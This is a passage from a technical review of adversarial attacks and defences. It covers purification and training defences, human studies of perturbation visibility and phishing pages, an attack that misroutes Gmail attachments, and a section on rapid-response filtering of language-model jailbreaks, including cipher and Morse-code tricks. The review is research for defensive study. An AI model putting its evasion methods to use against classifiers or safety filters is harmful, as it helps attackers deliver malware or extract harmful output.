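The paper's main text gives 22.6% for the best Lp-trained network, but its full results give 25.0%, so perceptual training gained either 3.6 or 1.2 points. Either gain is far smaller than the one on the five narrower attacks.

#### Steadier features and altered training pictures

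Variation regularisation, in the last row of the table, adds a penalty on variation to the training loss. Variation is the quantity in Dai and colleagues' bound that measures how far an attack can move the model's features. Adding the penalty to perceptual training raised accuracy under LPIPS attacks by 21%. It added 3.3 points on ImageNet-UA but lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 points.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues later tested the penalty on a CIFAR-10 network trained only on L2 attacks. Across twelve attacks, including all eight in the ImageNet-UA core, the penalty raised average accuracy from 44.3% to 48.9%. When the attacker could choose among these attacks for each picture, accuracy rose from 0.1% to 5.4%.

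They also tried a penalty that takes much less computation. It compares the model's outputs on the original picture and on a copy with random noise. It did about as well, at 49.2% and 6.2%, so much of the benefit may come from making the model generally less sensitive, without searching for the worst changes. None of the ten networks in this comparison exceeded 8.4% accuracy against an attacker who could choose the attack, which is worse than random guessing.

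Image augmentation means altering training pictures at random, without aiming the changes at the model. PixMix, for example, mixes photographs with fractals and other patterned images. Kaufmann and colleagues combined it with L∞ training on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy without attack | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix alone (smaller network) | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| L∞ at 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L∞ at 4/255 with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
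| L∞ at 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| L∞ at 8/255 with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |

PixMix improved both ordinary accuracy and robustness, while most of these defences reduce ordinary accuracy to gain robustness. It may have helped partly because its patterns resemble some of the test attacks, such as the rings that the Wood attack adds to a picture.

Augmentation helps much less without adversarial training. AugMix, a similar method, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 55.2% to 59.1% when the distortions were random, but only from 1.6% to 3.5% when the attacker optimised them.

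### Cleaning or rejecting inputs

#### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffPure uses such a model to clean a picture before classifying it:

1. Mix the picture x with random noise: x* = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise. The number α lies between 0 and 1, and the defender sets it so that the noise drowns the attacker's changes but leaves the content recognisable.
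2. Use the diffusion model to remove the noise step by step, which gives a cleaned picture x̂.
3. Pass x̂ to an ordinary classifier.

The defender needs no list of attacks and doesn't have to retrain the classifier. There is also a theoretical argument for the method. If the diffusion model works perfectly, the probability of getting a particular cleaned picture x̂ is proportional to

p(x̂) · exp( −α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)) )

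where p(x̂) measures how common such a picture is among natural ones. The first factor is tiny for unnatural pictures and the second is tiny for pictures far from the input. The output should therefore be a natural picture close to the original, without the attacker's pattern.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) rejects this argument. The argument assumes that the diffusion model estimates the noise correctly on any input, but the diffusion model is a neural network too, and an attacker can look for inputs on which its estimates are wrong. An attacker who follows the gradient through the whole system can make the purifier produce a picture that the classifier gets wrong. Kassis and colleagues prove that such an attack optimises the entire path from noisy picture to clean one. The proof removes the theoretical reason for expecting safety, but experiments are needed to measure how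 often the attack succeeds.

Kassis and colleagues give two reasons why purification looked strong in earlier experiments. One is faulty gradients. Following a gradient back through all the cleaning steps takes a lot of memory, so some researchers approximated it. Those who tried to compute it exactly made mistakes, such as rounding errors that shifted the time steps between the forward and backward calculations. Many also averaged over too few random samples.

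The other reason is that most tests purified the final attacked picture only once. Purification is random, so the same picture can fool the system on one attempt and not on the next. If a picture fools the system on 20% of attempts, a test with one attempt will usually count it as a success for the defence, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of fooling the system at least once.

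Kassis and colleagues corrected the gradients and then the test. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and the top two rows come from a separate experiment. GDMP is a variant that uses the input to guide each cleaning step.

| Test | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| One purification, earlier gradients | 62.1% | 24.5% |
| One purification, corrected gradients | 48.1% | 19.5% |
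| Ten purifications, all of which must be right | 17.2% | 7.0% |
| Ten purifications, majority vote | 39.5% | 16.8% |

A majority vote has been proposed as a better way to use purification. The system cleans ten copies of the input separately and gives the most common answer, so an attacker has to fool it on most of the copies at once.

They defeated this version with a different kind of attack. The noise tends to mask changes to individual pixels, so the attack smoothly alters whole neighbourhoods instead. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, using different weights at each position, and optimises these weights together with an ordinary change to the picture. An LPIPS limit of 0.05 keeps the result close to the original.

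Under majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet with all three classifiers tested. GDMP's accuracy never exceeded 0.4%. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure didn't help; accuracy was 0.78% (two of 256 images).

A later defence called MimicDiffusion generates its purified image entirely from noise and uses the input only as a guide. The original evaluation reported 92.7% robust accuracy, but its attack could not follow the gradient through the guidance, so it had almost no information about how to change the input. After this flaw was fixed, an L∞ attack reduced robust accuracy to 25.8% under majority vote and to 2.7% when all 128 purifications had to be classified correctly.

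These results assume that the attacker has the purifier's weights. Against an attack that only approximates the purifier's gradient, DiffPure with majority vote kept 72.3%, so a service that can keep its purifier secret may do better. Secrecy would not help much against plainly visible changes, because the purifier's noise has to preserve the content of the picture and would probably preserve a large sticker or a written word too.

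#### Training for low confidence

Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to give confident, correct answers throughout the perturbation set. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suspect that this is why robustness often ends just beyond the perturbation limit used in training. A network can sensibly extend low confidence, but not high confidence in one class, to all possible images. They therefore train the network to become less confident as an image moves away from the original, and reject inputs on which its confidence is low.

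1. Leave half of each batch unaltered, with the correct labels.
2. For each picture in the other half, search within an L∞ budget ε for the change δ that gives the highest confidence to any wrong class.
3. Replace the label with a mixture. A weight λ goes to the correct class, and the remaining 1 − λ is spread evenly over all the classes, where λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ.
4. Train on both halves.

With ten classes and ρ = 10, a perturbation that uses one tenth of the budget gives λ = 0.35, so the network should assign a probability of about 41% to the correct class and 6.5% to each of the others. At half the budget, λ is 0.001 and the target probability is almost exactly 10% for every class. After training, the defender sets the confidence threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images it would have classified correctly.

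Stutz and colleagues use a small example to show why confidence-calibrated training can preserve ordinary accuracy. Suppose there are only two inputs, 0 and ε, with different labels, and 0 comes up 30% of the time. An attacker can turn either input into the other within the allowed budget, so standard adversarial training requires the model to assign both labels to the same point, and even the best model errs 30% of the time. Confidence-calibrated training requires only low confidence on an attacked input, so the best model makes no errors.

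The network was trained only on L∞ attacks, but with rejection it was more robust than a network with standard adversarial training to larger L∞ changes and to L2, L1 and L0 attacks, where L0 limits the number of altered values. It was also more robust to adversarial frames, which are visible borders of altered pixels around the picture, and kept more of its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

A standard PGD attack would be a poor test of this defence. It lowers the model's confidence in the correct class, which tends to spread confidence evenly over all the classes, and the system rejects inputs with such a spread. Stutz and colleagues therefore built attacks that raise confidence in a wrong class. For each norm they ran seven attacks, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and counted the worst result for each picture. This is a thorough test, but the defence's own designers ran it, and such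 tests have missed a lot in the case of purification defences.

Rejecting an attacked picture doesn't count as an error, as under Lechner and colleagues' scoring rule. That scoring doesn't suit a self-driving car, which still has to stop or drive on at a junction if it rejects a picture of a snow-covered stop sign.

### Updating after deployment

A fixed model has a weakness that better training doesn't remove, as Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out: an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of ordinary inputs and an attacker may submit 10,000. The attacker finds a mistake after 50 tries on average and submits it again for the remaining 9,950, which gives an error rate of 99.5%. For an ordinary error rate r and m submissions, it is

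(m − 1/r) / m

To keep this below 5% over 10,000 submissions, the classifier could make only about one mistake in 10,000 ordinary inputs. Abstention lowers r, but the same argument applies unless r reaches zero. Random answers don't solve the problem either, because if the model gives a wrong answer more than half the time on even one input, the attacker can keep submitting that input.

Goodfellow's example is a detector of faked photographs. A propagandist can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts and see which ones the detector flags. If one gets through, the propagandist can spread it widely, and having passed the detector makes it more credible. A detector that catches 99% of randomly chosen fakes offers little protection against this strategy.

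Goodfellow proposes dynamic models, which keep changing while in use. The simplest version remembers every input and abstains when it sees one again, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating an input that fooled it. Goodfellow offers this only as a demonstration, because an attacker can easily defeat it by adding a little noise to each copy. The model would also abstain when an honest user sends the same input twice. An attacker with a copy of the model could collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance and submit each one once, causing an error rate of 100%. Goodfellow hopes that unpredictable updates will eventually make a stolen copy out of date.

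He also suggests limiting how many queries each user can make and asking people to label suspicious inputs, but the article reports no experiments. He expects that several such measures will have to work together and that adding only one may bring no measurable benefit, which makes the proposal hard to test one part at a time.

#### Learning new attacks without forgetting old ones

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested continual robust training, which changes the model only when the defender learns of a new attack. The defender first trains the model on the known attacks for 100 passes through the data, then adapts it with ten more passes each time a new attack appears.

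The main danger of updating a network on a new attack is forgetting, the loss of robustness to earlier attacks. A network trained on L2 attacks had 69.7% accuracy against them, which fell to 45.5% after an update on StAdv alone. A further update on L∞ alone cut its accuracy under StAdv from 54.5% to 11.2%.

One remedy is to keep training on the old attacks during each update. Another is to penalise the distance between the model's logits (the class scores before they become probabilities) for the original image and for the attacked one. This resembles variation regularisation, except that variation regularisation compares attacked versions of an image with each other.

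The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy when the attacker may use any attack the defender knows about so far. In the last column, the program picks one known attack for each batch and favours those on which the model's recent loss is high.

| Known attacks | Update on newest attack only | Newest attack only, with penalty | All known attacks, maximum objective | One known attack per batch, with penalty |
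|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| L2, StAdv | 41.1% | 55.0% | 51.3% | 55.8% |
| L2, StAdv, L∞ | 8.0% | 36.7% | 35.2% | 35.7% |
| L2, StAdv, L∞, ReColor | 2.5% | 19.2% | 36.0% | 34.9% |

The penalty reduces forgetting, but after three updates it can't replace training on the old attacks. The two right-hand methods have similar results in the last row, and each took about 27 hours in total, so the penalty has no clear advantage by then.

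The penalty's advantage comes before the first update. Under StAdv, an attack not yet used in training, the L2-trained network classified only 2.1% of images correctly without the penalty and 48.2% with it. The penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points and doubled the initial training time to 17 hours. The benefit depends heavily on the penalty's strength. In a separate test at half the strength, accuracy under StAdv was only 17.4%.

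The team then tested 144 pairs of old and new attacks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Using the penalty during the update usually raised accuracy under the worse of the two attacks, in one case by 8.7 points. The random-noise penalty, which takes little compute and had helped in initial training, often made results worse during updates.

Training from scratch on all four attacks reached 37.4% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than either updating method, but took 61 hours. It also beat updating on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. The team used AutoAttack for the Lp attacks but gave StAdv and ReColor only 20 optimisation steps, so a stronger version of either might lower all these scores.

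#### Rapid response for language models

Continual training needs a program that can generate the new attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, start from a single example. They study jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce harmful text it would normally refuse to write. Their most effective method has four steps:

1. Find a successful jailbreak by monitoring the system.
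2. Ask another language model to write imitations that use the same trick to request other harmful things, up to 1,000 for each trick.
3. Train the filter that reads incoming prompts on these imitations and on harmless prompts.
4. Set the filter's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

One study tested six kinds of jailbreak on three language models, including GPT-4o. After a filter had seen one example of each kind, the success rate of new prompts using the same tricks fell by 99.6%. For variants the filter had not seen, it fell by 93.6%. For example, a filter trained on requests written in a simple letter-substitution cipher might then face requests in Morse code.

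When the filter trained without the imitations, jailbreaks succeeded about 12% of the time across both sets of tests, compared with 1.3% when it trained on all of them. Using a more capable model to write the imitations also helped, though less consistently. Another method had a language model write text patterns for the filter to block. It worked well against the original tricks but much worse against the variants.

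The researchers chose the variants themselves, and nobody tried to exploit the response system. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who understood the system might design jailbreaks to target its weaknesses. The small measured rise in refusals of harmless prompts may also understate the true rise, because the researchers trained the filter on harmless prompts from the same collection they used to test it.

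Rapid response relies on monitoring to catch the first jailbreak, and by then the model has already answered. The method suits cases where misuse takes many conversations, or where attackers practise on minor requests before trying dangerous ones. Peng and colleagues say it may not be enough by itself if a single answer could cause serious harm.

### What each defence must know, and when

Every defence here depends on some information or assumption about the attack, even those that need no list of attacks.

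| Defence | What the defender must know or assume | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training on several attacks | A program that generates each attack | Before training |
| Perceptual training | The harmful changes are small under LPIPS | Before training |
| PixMix with L∞ training | Random patterns and small changes prepare the model for the real attack | Before training |
| Diffusion purification | Noise will remove the harmful change but leave the content | Before deployment |
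| Confidence-calibrated training | Low confidence will extend from L∞ changes to the real attack | Before training |
| Continual robust training | A program that generates the new attack | After someone discovers it |
| Rapid response | One example of a successful attack | After it succeeds |

Assumptions made before deployment are hard to check because the defender has no examples of the attack the defence will face. Defences that update after deployment use evidence instead, but it arrives late and sometimes in a form they cannot use directly. For example, operators of a video filter are more likely to find a few pirated copies than the software that made them. To use continual training, they would first have to work out the distortion from those copies and write a program that reproduces it. Rapid response avoids this step for text because a language model can imitate a prompt. Peng and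 colleagues did not test whether an image generator could do the same for a distorted film frame.

The number of mistakes a network makes before it is updated depends mostly on how quickly the defender notices the attack. Suppose attackers submit 1,000 warped pictures a day to the L2-trained network and nobody notices for ten days. By Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues' figures, the ordinary network would make about 9,790 mistakes in that time, and the network with the penalty about 5,180. Attackers could submit fewer than 170 more pictures during the two to four hours the update takes, and about 2,500 during the 61 hours of training from scratch. Noticing the attack three days earlier would therefore prevent more mistakes than any improvement in the speed of the update.

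## Experiments on what human observers notice and accept

How quickly a defender notices an attack depends partly on whether the people who see the altered inputs become suspicious and raise the alarm. Human judgment also settles the correct label, and so whether the model made a mistake. An alteration can arouse suspicion without changing the correct label, as when people still recognise a stop sign covered in stickers but also notice the stickers. An alteration can also change the label without arousing suspicion, as when a 3 is neatly redrawn as a 5.

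### Whether the label survives

An Lp budget is supposed to keep a perturbation from changing an image's correct label. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested this on 399 people in three online experiments, one per norm. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 pictures. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered only to fool a neural network, and a third saw pictures altered by about the same amount to mislead people as well. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

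| Size of the change | Pictures | Unaltered | Aimed at the network | Aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0: on average 35 to 38 of 784 pixels | MNIST digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞: 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor. For the CIFAR-10 pictures, a program used SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. It raised SSIM for one group and lowered it for the other while keeping the Lp distance the same. Two pictures at the same Lp distance from an original can therefore differ greatly in how well people recognise them.

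However, the CIFAR-10 budgets were large. The L2 budget of 6 is twelve times the usual budget today, and the L∞ budget of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not fool people.

Even at 8/255, some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong, and judged 727 of them invalid for this reason. A picture counted as valid if two of four raters gave its original label, or if one human rater did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the human raters saw the same wrong class as the model. Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. These figures are uncertain, because the raters were three members of the research team and the AI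 model GPT-4. But even if they are right, more than 70% of the model's errors were on valid pictures.

#### Small changes that a model should not ignore

A model trained to ignore every small change will also ignore the few that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for such changes in MNIST digits. Their program takes a digit, finds the most similar training image of a different digit (allowing for small rotations and shifts), and copies over part of the difference. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand under the same limits.

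Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the picture agreed on a new label. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the human editor on 26%. At 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the editor on 88%. A separate L0 attack, whose successful examples changed a median of 25 pixels, succeeded on 55%.

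They showed these pictures to a network mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 pictures, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited pictures, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees accuracy measured against the original labels.

Robust training made networks less likely to agree with people about images whose perturbations had changed people's answers. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33% of these images, and an adversarially trained network agreed on none. This comparison used few images, but networks trained with larger budgets also did steadily worse.

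Tramèr and colleagues explain why a single perturbation budget can't separate harmless changes from meaningful ones. For a picture x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters its true label. Unless the distance measure matches human judgment perfectly, some pictures will also allow a larger change that leaves the label alone. On those pictures, a model that is robust only up to ε* may fail on the larger, harmless change, and a model that is robust beyond ε* must get the smaller, meaningful change wrong. In one ImageNet photograph, for example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is an L2 change of 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. So no L2 budget can make a model keep its label under the noise and change it for the pineapple.

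A better distance measure would help, but a perfect one can't be built yet. The team proves that building one is as hard as solving the classification task, since anyone who had it could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one.

The MNIST budgets are far larger than those for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained strongly robust models. Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 pictures suggest that the conflict now also occurs on CIFAR-10.

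Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, drops the limit on the size of changes to a picture. The attack makes large, obvious changes so that people should no longer recognise the picture but the model keeps its original answer. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. Detectors that rely on the model's confidence caught none of these pictures, so a system that abstains only when confidence is low may not abstain on them. A detector that examined the model's internal features caught all of them, but Borji found a way to evade it.

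#### Visible distortions that keep the label

Large changes to a picture can also leave its correct label the same, and ImageNet-UA depends on this. Kaufmann and colleagues checked their eight core attacks by asking people to choose the right label from a list or mark the picture as too corrupted. Four people rated each picture, and the majority answer counted.

| Pictures | Correct | Corrupted or ambiguous |
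|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Gabor | 93.4% | 4.0% |
| JPEG | 93.4% | 0.6% |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0% | 6.2% |
| Pixel | 92.6% | 1.8% |
| Elastic | 92.0% | 2.0% |
| Wood | 91.4% | 1.8% |
| Snow | 90.0% | 3.2% |
| Glitch | 80.2% | 16.0% |

The paper reports an average of 91.2% for the attacked pictures, but the eight figures average 90.8%. Either way, people did far better than the models. Under Kaleidoscope, people were right on 93.0% of pictures, compared with 0.7% for the L∞-trained ResNet-50. Glitch is the exception, and a model's errors there may be partly due to unreadable pictures.

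The task was easier than free recognition because raters were told that one of the listed labels was definitely present and were asked to avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary. People who had to name the object unaided would probably do somewhat worse, but hardly by enough to close a ninety-point gap.

### Whether anyone notices

A person can label a picture correctly and still see that something is wrong with it. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) used a behavioural experiment to find the point at which people just begin to notice a change. It tested several distances, including pixel norms, SSIM and distances between a network's internal features, and none matched people's judgments. The pixel norm with p = 3 came closest, but with a lot of variation.

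Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with LPIPS, the learned distance used in perceptual training. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, people generally found attacks with larger LPIPS distances easier to see. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a distance can rank kinds of attack well on average and still be inaccurate for many individual pictures.

#### Testing a claim that nobody can tell

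Attacks that change colours or textures have no norm budget to keep the changes subtle, so their designers must test on people whether the results look realistic. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 crowd workers saw an original and an altered picture side by side for three seconds and chose the one that looked more realistic. They chose the recoloured picture 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the altered picture from the original.

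In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) retested the recolouring attack and five others, and found that all six were perceptible. Each of their 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 attacked ImageNet pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

Fazlija and colleagues also call an attack imperceptible only if there is positive evidence that the average ratings of real and altered pictures differ by no more than 0.2 points. None of the attacks met this standard. In most studies, researchers call an attack imperceptible if they find no significant difference, but a study with few or careless participants may miss a difference that exists. Careless participants were a real concern here, since of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 17 failed a colour-vision test, 16 failed a comprehension test and 5 failed the attention checks.

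The two studies of the recolouring attack also differ in other ways. Fazlija and colleagues' participants had no three-second limit, and the pictures they saw had to fool an adversarially trained network, which may have required larger changes. So people may still fail to notice the attack when they look only briefly.

Results also depend heavily on the attack. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background compared clean pictures with pictures containing an adversarial patch. They picked out 94.5% of the patches from an earlier method and 4.2% of those from a new one designed to blend in.

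Some detection rates are weak evidence of how visible an attack is. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants who knew to look for changes flagged 42% of attacked pictures at an L∞ budget of 16 colour steps and 27.4% at 8. Without the share of clean pictures they flagged by mistake, we can't tell whether 42% is better than guessing. A second test told people that exactly half of 40 pictures were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. But all 40 were altered, ten by each of four methods, so the detection rates had to average about 50% however visible the attacks were. The results (84% for one method, about 30% for another) rank the methods but don't measure how noticeable any of them is.

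#### Fake login pages

A phishing page imitates a real site to steal passwords, so it has to get past both an automatic detector and the person it targets. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) ran two studies, each with 235 Americans, to test how well people recognize these pages. Every participant judged 15 screenshots, seven of them legitimate. In one study, the remaining eight were ordinary phishing pages. In the other study, four were pages the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and four were real attackers' pages that had got past a commercial product.

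| Phishing pages | Share that participants recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered in the laboratory: added typos | 85% |
| Altered in the laboratory: small images in the footer, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
| Made by real attackers | 63% |

The size of a change was a poor predictor of how suspicious it looked. Three of 89 usable comments on pages with a new background image mentioned the background, while 69 of 93 comments on pages with typos mentioned the typos. One participant, a customer of the bank Wells Fargo, called a fake page with a visible password "legitimately legit". In general, people did slightly worse on brands whose sites they visited often, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to overconfidence.

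They conclude that the three visual changes fool people about as well as ordinary phishing does. They haven't quite shown this by Fazlija and colleagues' standard, because they only failed to find a significant difference. With 235 answers per type of change, each percentage has a margin of error of about six points, so they could have missed a modest effect.

The figure for real attackers' pages is also hard to interpret. People recognised these pages more often than ordinary phishing pages, but there were no unaltered versions of them for comparison. Either the attackers' evasive changes or simply poor workmanship may explain the difference.

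Attackers can benefit even from conspicuous changes. The detector in the study caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages. If people miss 49% of the remaining 2%, an ordinary page succeeds about 1% of the time. People miss only 15% of pages with typos, so adding typos helps the attacker if more than about 7% of those pages (0.98/15) get past the detector.

#### Compression, detectors and people

An attacker who uploads a picture may also have to get it through the site's image compression. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia et al., 2025) tests four black-box attacks against compression, an automatic detector and human inspection. All four make a classifier mistake cats for dogs by submitting many versions of a picture and watching the classifier's confidence scores. SimBA changes pixels step by step, SimBA-DCT changes the picture's frequencies in the same way, and the Square Attack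 overlays coloured squares. ECLIPSE, the paper's own attack, smooths its changes by blurring.

| Attack | Survived JPEG compression | Detector's score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | People who saw no change or a slight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |

SimBA-DCT's changes were the hardest for people to see, but almost none of its images still worked after compression. The Square Attack's images worked after compression much more often, but were easy for both people and the detector to spot. ECLIPSE had the best balance, yet more than four fifths of its images failed after an ordinary JPEG conversion.

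The paper's conclusion reports that ECLIPSE succeeded after compression in 89% of cases, meaning that the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.3 for that share of pictures. Since the attack stops once this confidence passes 0.5, a drop of 0.3 could easily undo it. The 18.7% figure counts pictures for which confidence fell by less than 0.05 and is safer to use.

The visibility survey of 127 mostly young people used an L∞ budget of 0.05, while the other two tests used 0.1, so the changes to the pictures that survived compression were probably easier to see than the last column suggests. ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries per picture, which would be a serious obstacle on a site that closes accounts after a few bad uploads.

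### From noticing to raising the alarm

Nearly all these participants knew that some of the pictures or pages might be fake. Yuan and colleagues deliberately warned theirs, to estimate the best that users could do. Someone hurrying through email on a phone would probably catch fewer fakes. But the screenshots left out the web address, which might have helped participants spot some of the fake pages.

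Visibility scores hardly matter when viewers side with the attacker, as viewers of a pirated boxing stream do, or when nobody is watching. In both cases, an attack that every participant in an experiment notices could still work well.

None of these studies measured whether people who noticed an attack would report it. Suppose 63% of visitors recognise a phishing page, the rate for the real attackers' pages, and one in twenty of those reports it. On average, the first report comes after about 32 visitors, when the page has already fooled about 12 of them. The page with typos, which 85% recognise, would fool about four before the first report. If only one in a hundred of those who recognise the page reports it, these numbers rise to about 59 and 18, so people's willingness to report can matter more than how well the attacker hides the change.

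## Tests of working products

A phishing page has to get past a detector and then a person, and many products put more obstacles than that in an attacker's way. An email service scans an attachment several times, and a car's camera films a road sign over and over before the car reaches it. An attack succeeds at the model level when a model gives a wrong answer. It succeeds at the system level when the attacker gets the intended result, such as a delivered virus or a car that ignores a stop sign. For an attack that depends on one wrong answer,

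system-level success = (share of attempts that fool the model) × (share of those mistakes that the rest of the system lets through)

Experiments on an isolated model measure only the first factor. A test of a whole product measures both, but it usually involves few trials, and the maker can change the product afterwards.

### Gmail's attachment scanner

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked the system that screens attachments in Gmail. All ten authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and they had the Gmail team's permission. Gmail can't afford to run its most advanced scanners on every file, so it works in three stages:

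1. A fast scanner looks for the signatures of known malware.
2. A router works out what type of file it is.
3. A scanner specialised in that type looks for less obvious signs of malware.

A neural network called Magika does part of the routing. If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner for Windows programs, and the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

Google had published Magika's weights and Gmail used the same ones, so anyone had white-box access. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end. The team adapted an existing gradient-guided search for attacking language models. The search finds the bytes that most influence the answer and replaces them with more harmful values.

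| What the attacker has | Bytes changed | Files misrouted |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail's exact weights; the file need not still work | 5 | 90% |
| Gmail's exact weights; the file must still work | 13 | 90% |
| One similar model; Gmail's weights are retrained and secret | 10 | 35% |
| 512 similar models; Gmail uses the new defence | 50 | 20% |

The second row covers seven common formats, including PDFs, Office documents and JavaScript. With more than 13 bytes, the attack misrouted every file.

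This is the best evidence so far that gradient-guided attacks can matter in production. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that criminals rarely use gradients because they usually have an easier method. Here, though, the usual method is laborious because attackers must disguise the malware well enough to fool a specialised scanner, while the gradient search needs only a free download.

The study gives weaker support to the assumption that attackers make small changes, because altered malware only has to keep working. Most common formats have room for 1,000 harmless alterations near the start of the file. Nasr and colleagues count bytes to compare defences and say that a motivated attacker could change more.

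#### From a misrouted file to a delivered one

The 90% figure measures how often files were misrouted, not how often Gmail delivered them. Gmail blocks files whose names end in .exe, and it appears to send files ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. To test the whole system, the team therefore took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed and removed the .pdf ending from its name. They also altered the file to mislead older file-type tools as well as Magika. Gmail delivered it to their second account, and it still opened on a computer running Ubuntu Linux.

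One delivered file proves that a file could get through, but it is little evidence of how often the attack would work. On some computers, the recipient would have to restore the missing file extension before the file would open.

#### The defence that Google deployed

Adversarial training did badly. The team trained models against changes of 5, 10 and 15 bytes, and each model failed almost completely when an attacker changed more bytes than it was trained to resist. Accuracy on ordinary files also fell, from 99% to 97% for the 10-byte model and to below 90% for the 15-byte model.

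Secrecy alone helped only against attackers with few resources. An attacker who trained many similar models and looked for changes that fooled all of them succeeded almost as often as one who had the real weights. Defenses failed in the same way when they hid which parts of the file the model reads.

Google's new defence adds a secret key. The system cuts the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and scrambles each block with one round of AES, a standard encryption method. It then passes the result to a model trained on scrambled files. Without the key, an attacker can't tell how changing a byte will alter the model's input. Full encryption uses at least ten rounds, but accuracy dropped significantly as the team added rounds. A single round takes less than a microsecond per file.

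The fall from 90% to 20% exaggerates the effect of the scrambling, because only the first attacker had the exact weights. Someone who stole the key and the new weights could still succeed. Nasr and colleagues also report that an attacker who works directly on the deployed model succeeds more often. Enough random changes also cause mistakes. Google has removed the advantage of having the public copy, and the attacks in the study no longer work on Gmail.

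### Antivirus products

Tests of commercial antivirus software cover many more products but give less detail about each. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, altered a sample of the Petya ransomware to evade a publicly known malware classifier, without access to any commercial product. They then uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through dozens of antivirus engines. The alteration reduced the number of engines that detected the sample from 59 to 40. It added material from harmless programs, and such additions were large, averaging about 700 kilobytes in their experiments.

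That result comes from a single sample, so it may not be typical. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports a larger test on VirusTotal, which had 70 antivirus engines at the time. The programs used to generate evasive malware were effective against EMBER, the open classifier they had trained to fool. Most of the ten leading antivirus products resisted the generated samples, but some did less well, and certain products outside the ten missed many samples from most of the generators.

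An average over all 70 engines would hide this difference, which matters a lot to someone who has only one installed. VirusTotal also shows only part of each product's protection. Antivirus software on a computer can watch what a program does once it starts, so it may still prevent damage from a file that passes the scan.

### Traffic signs

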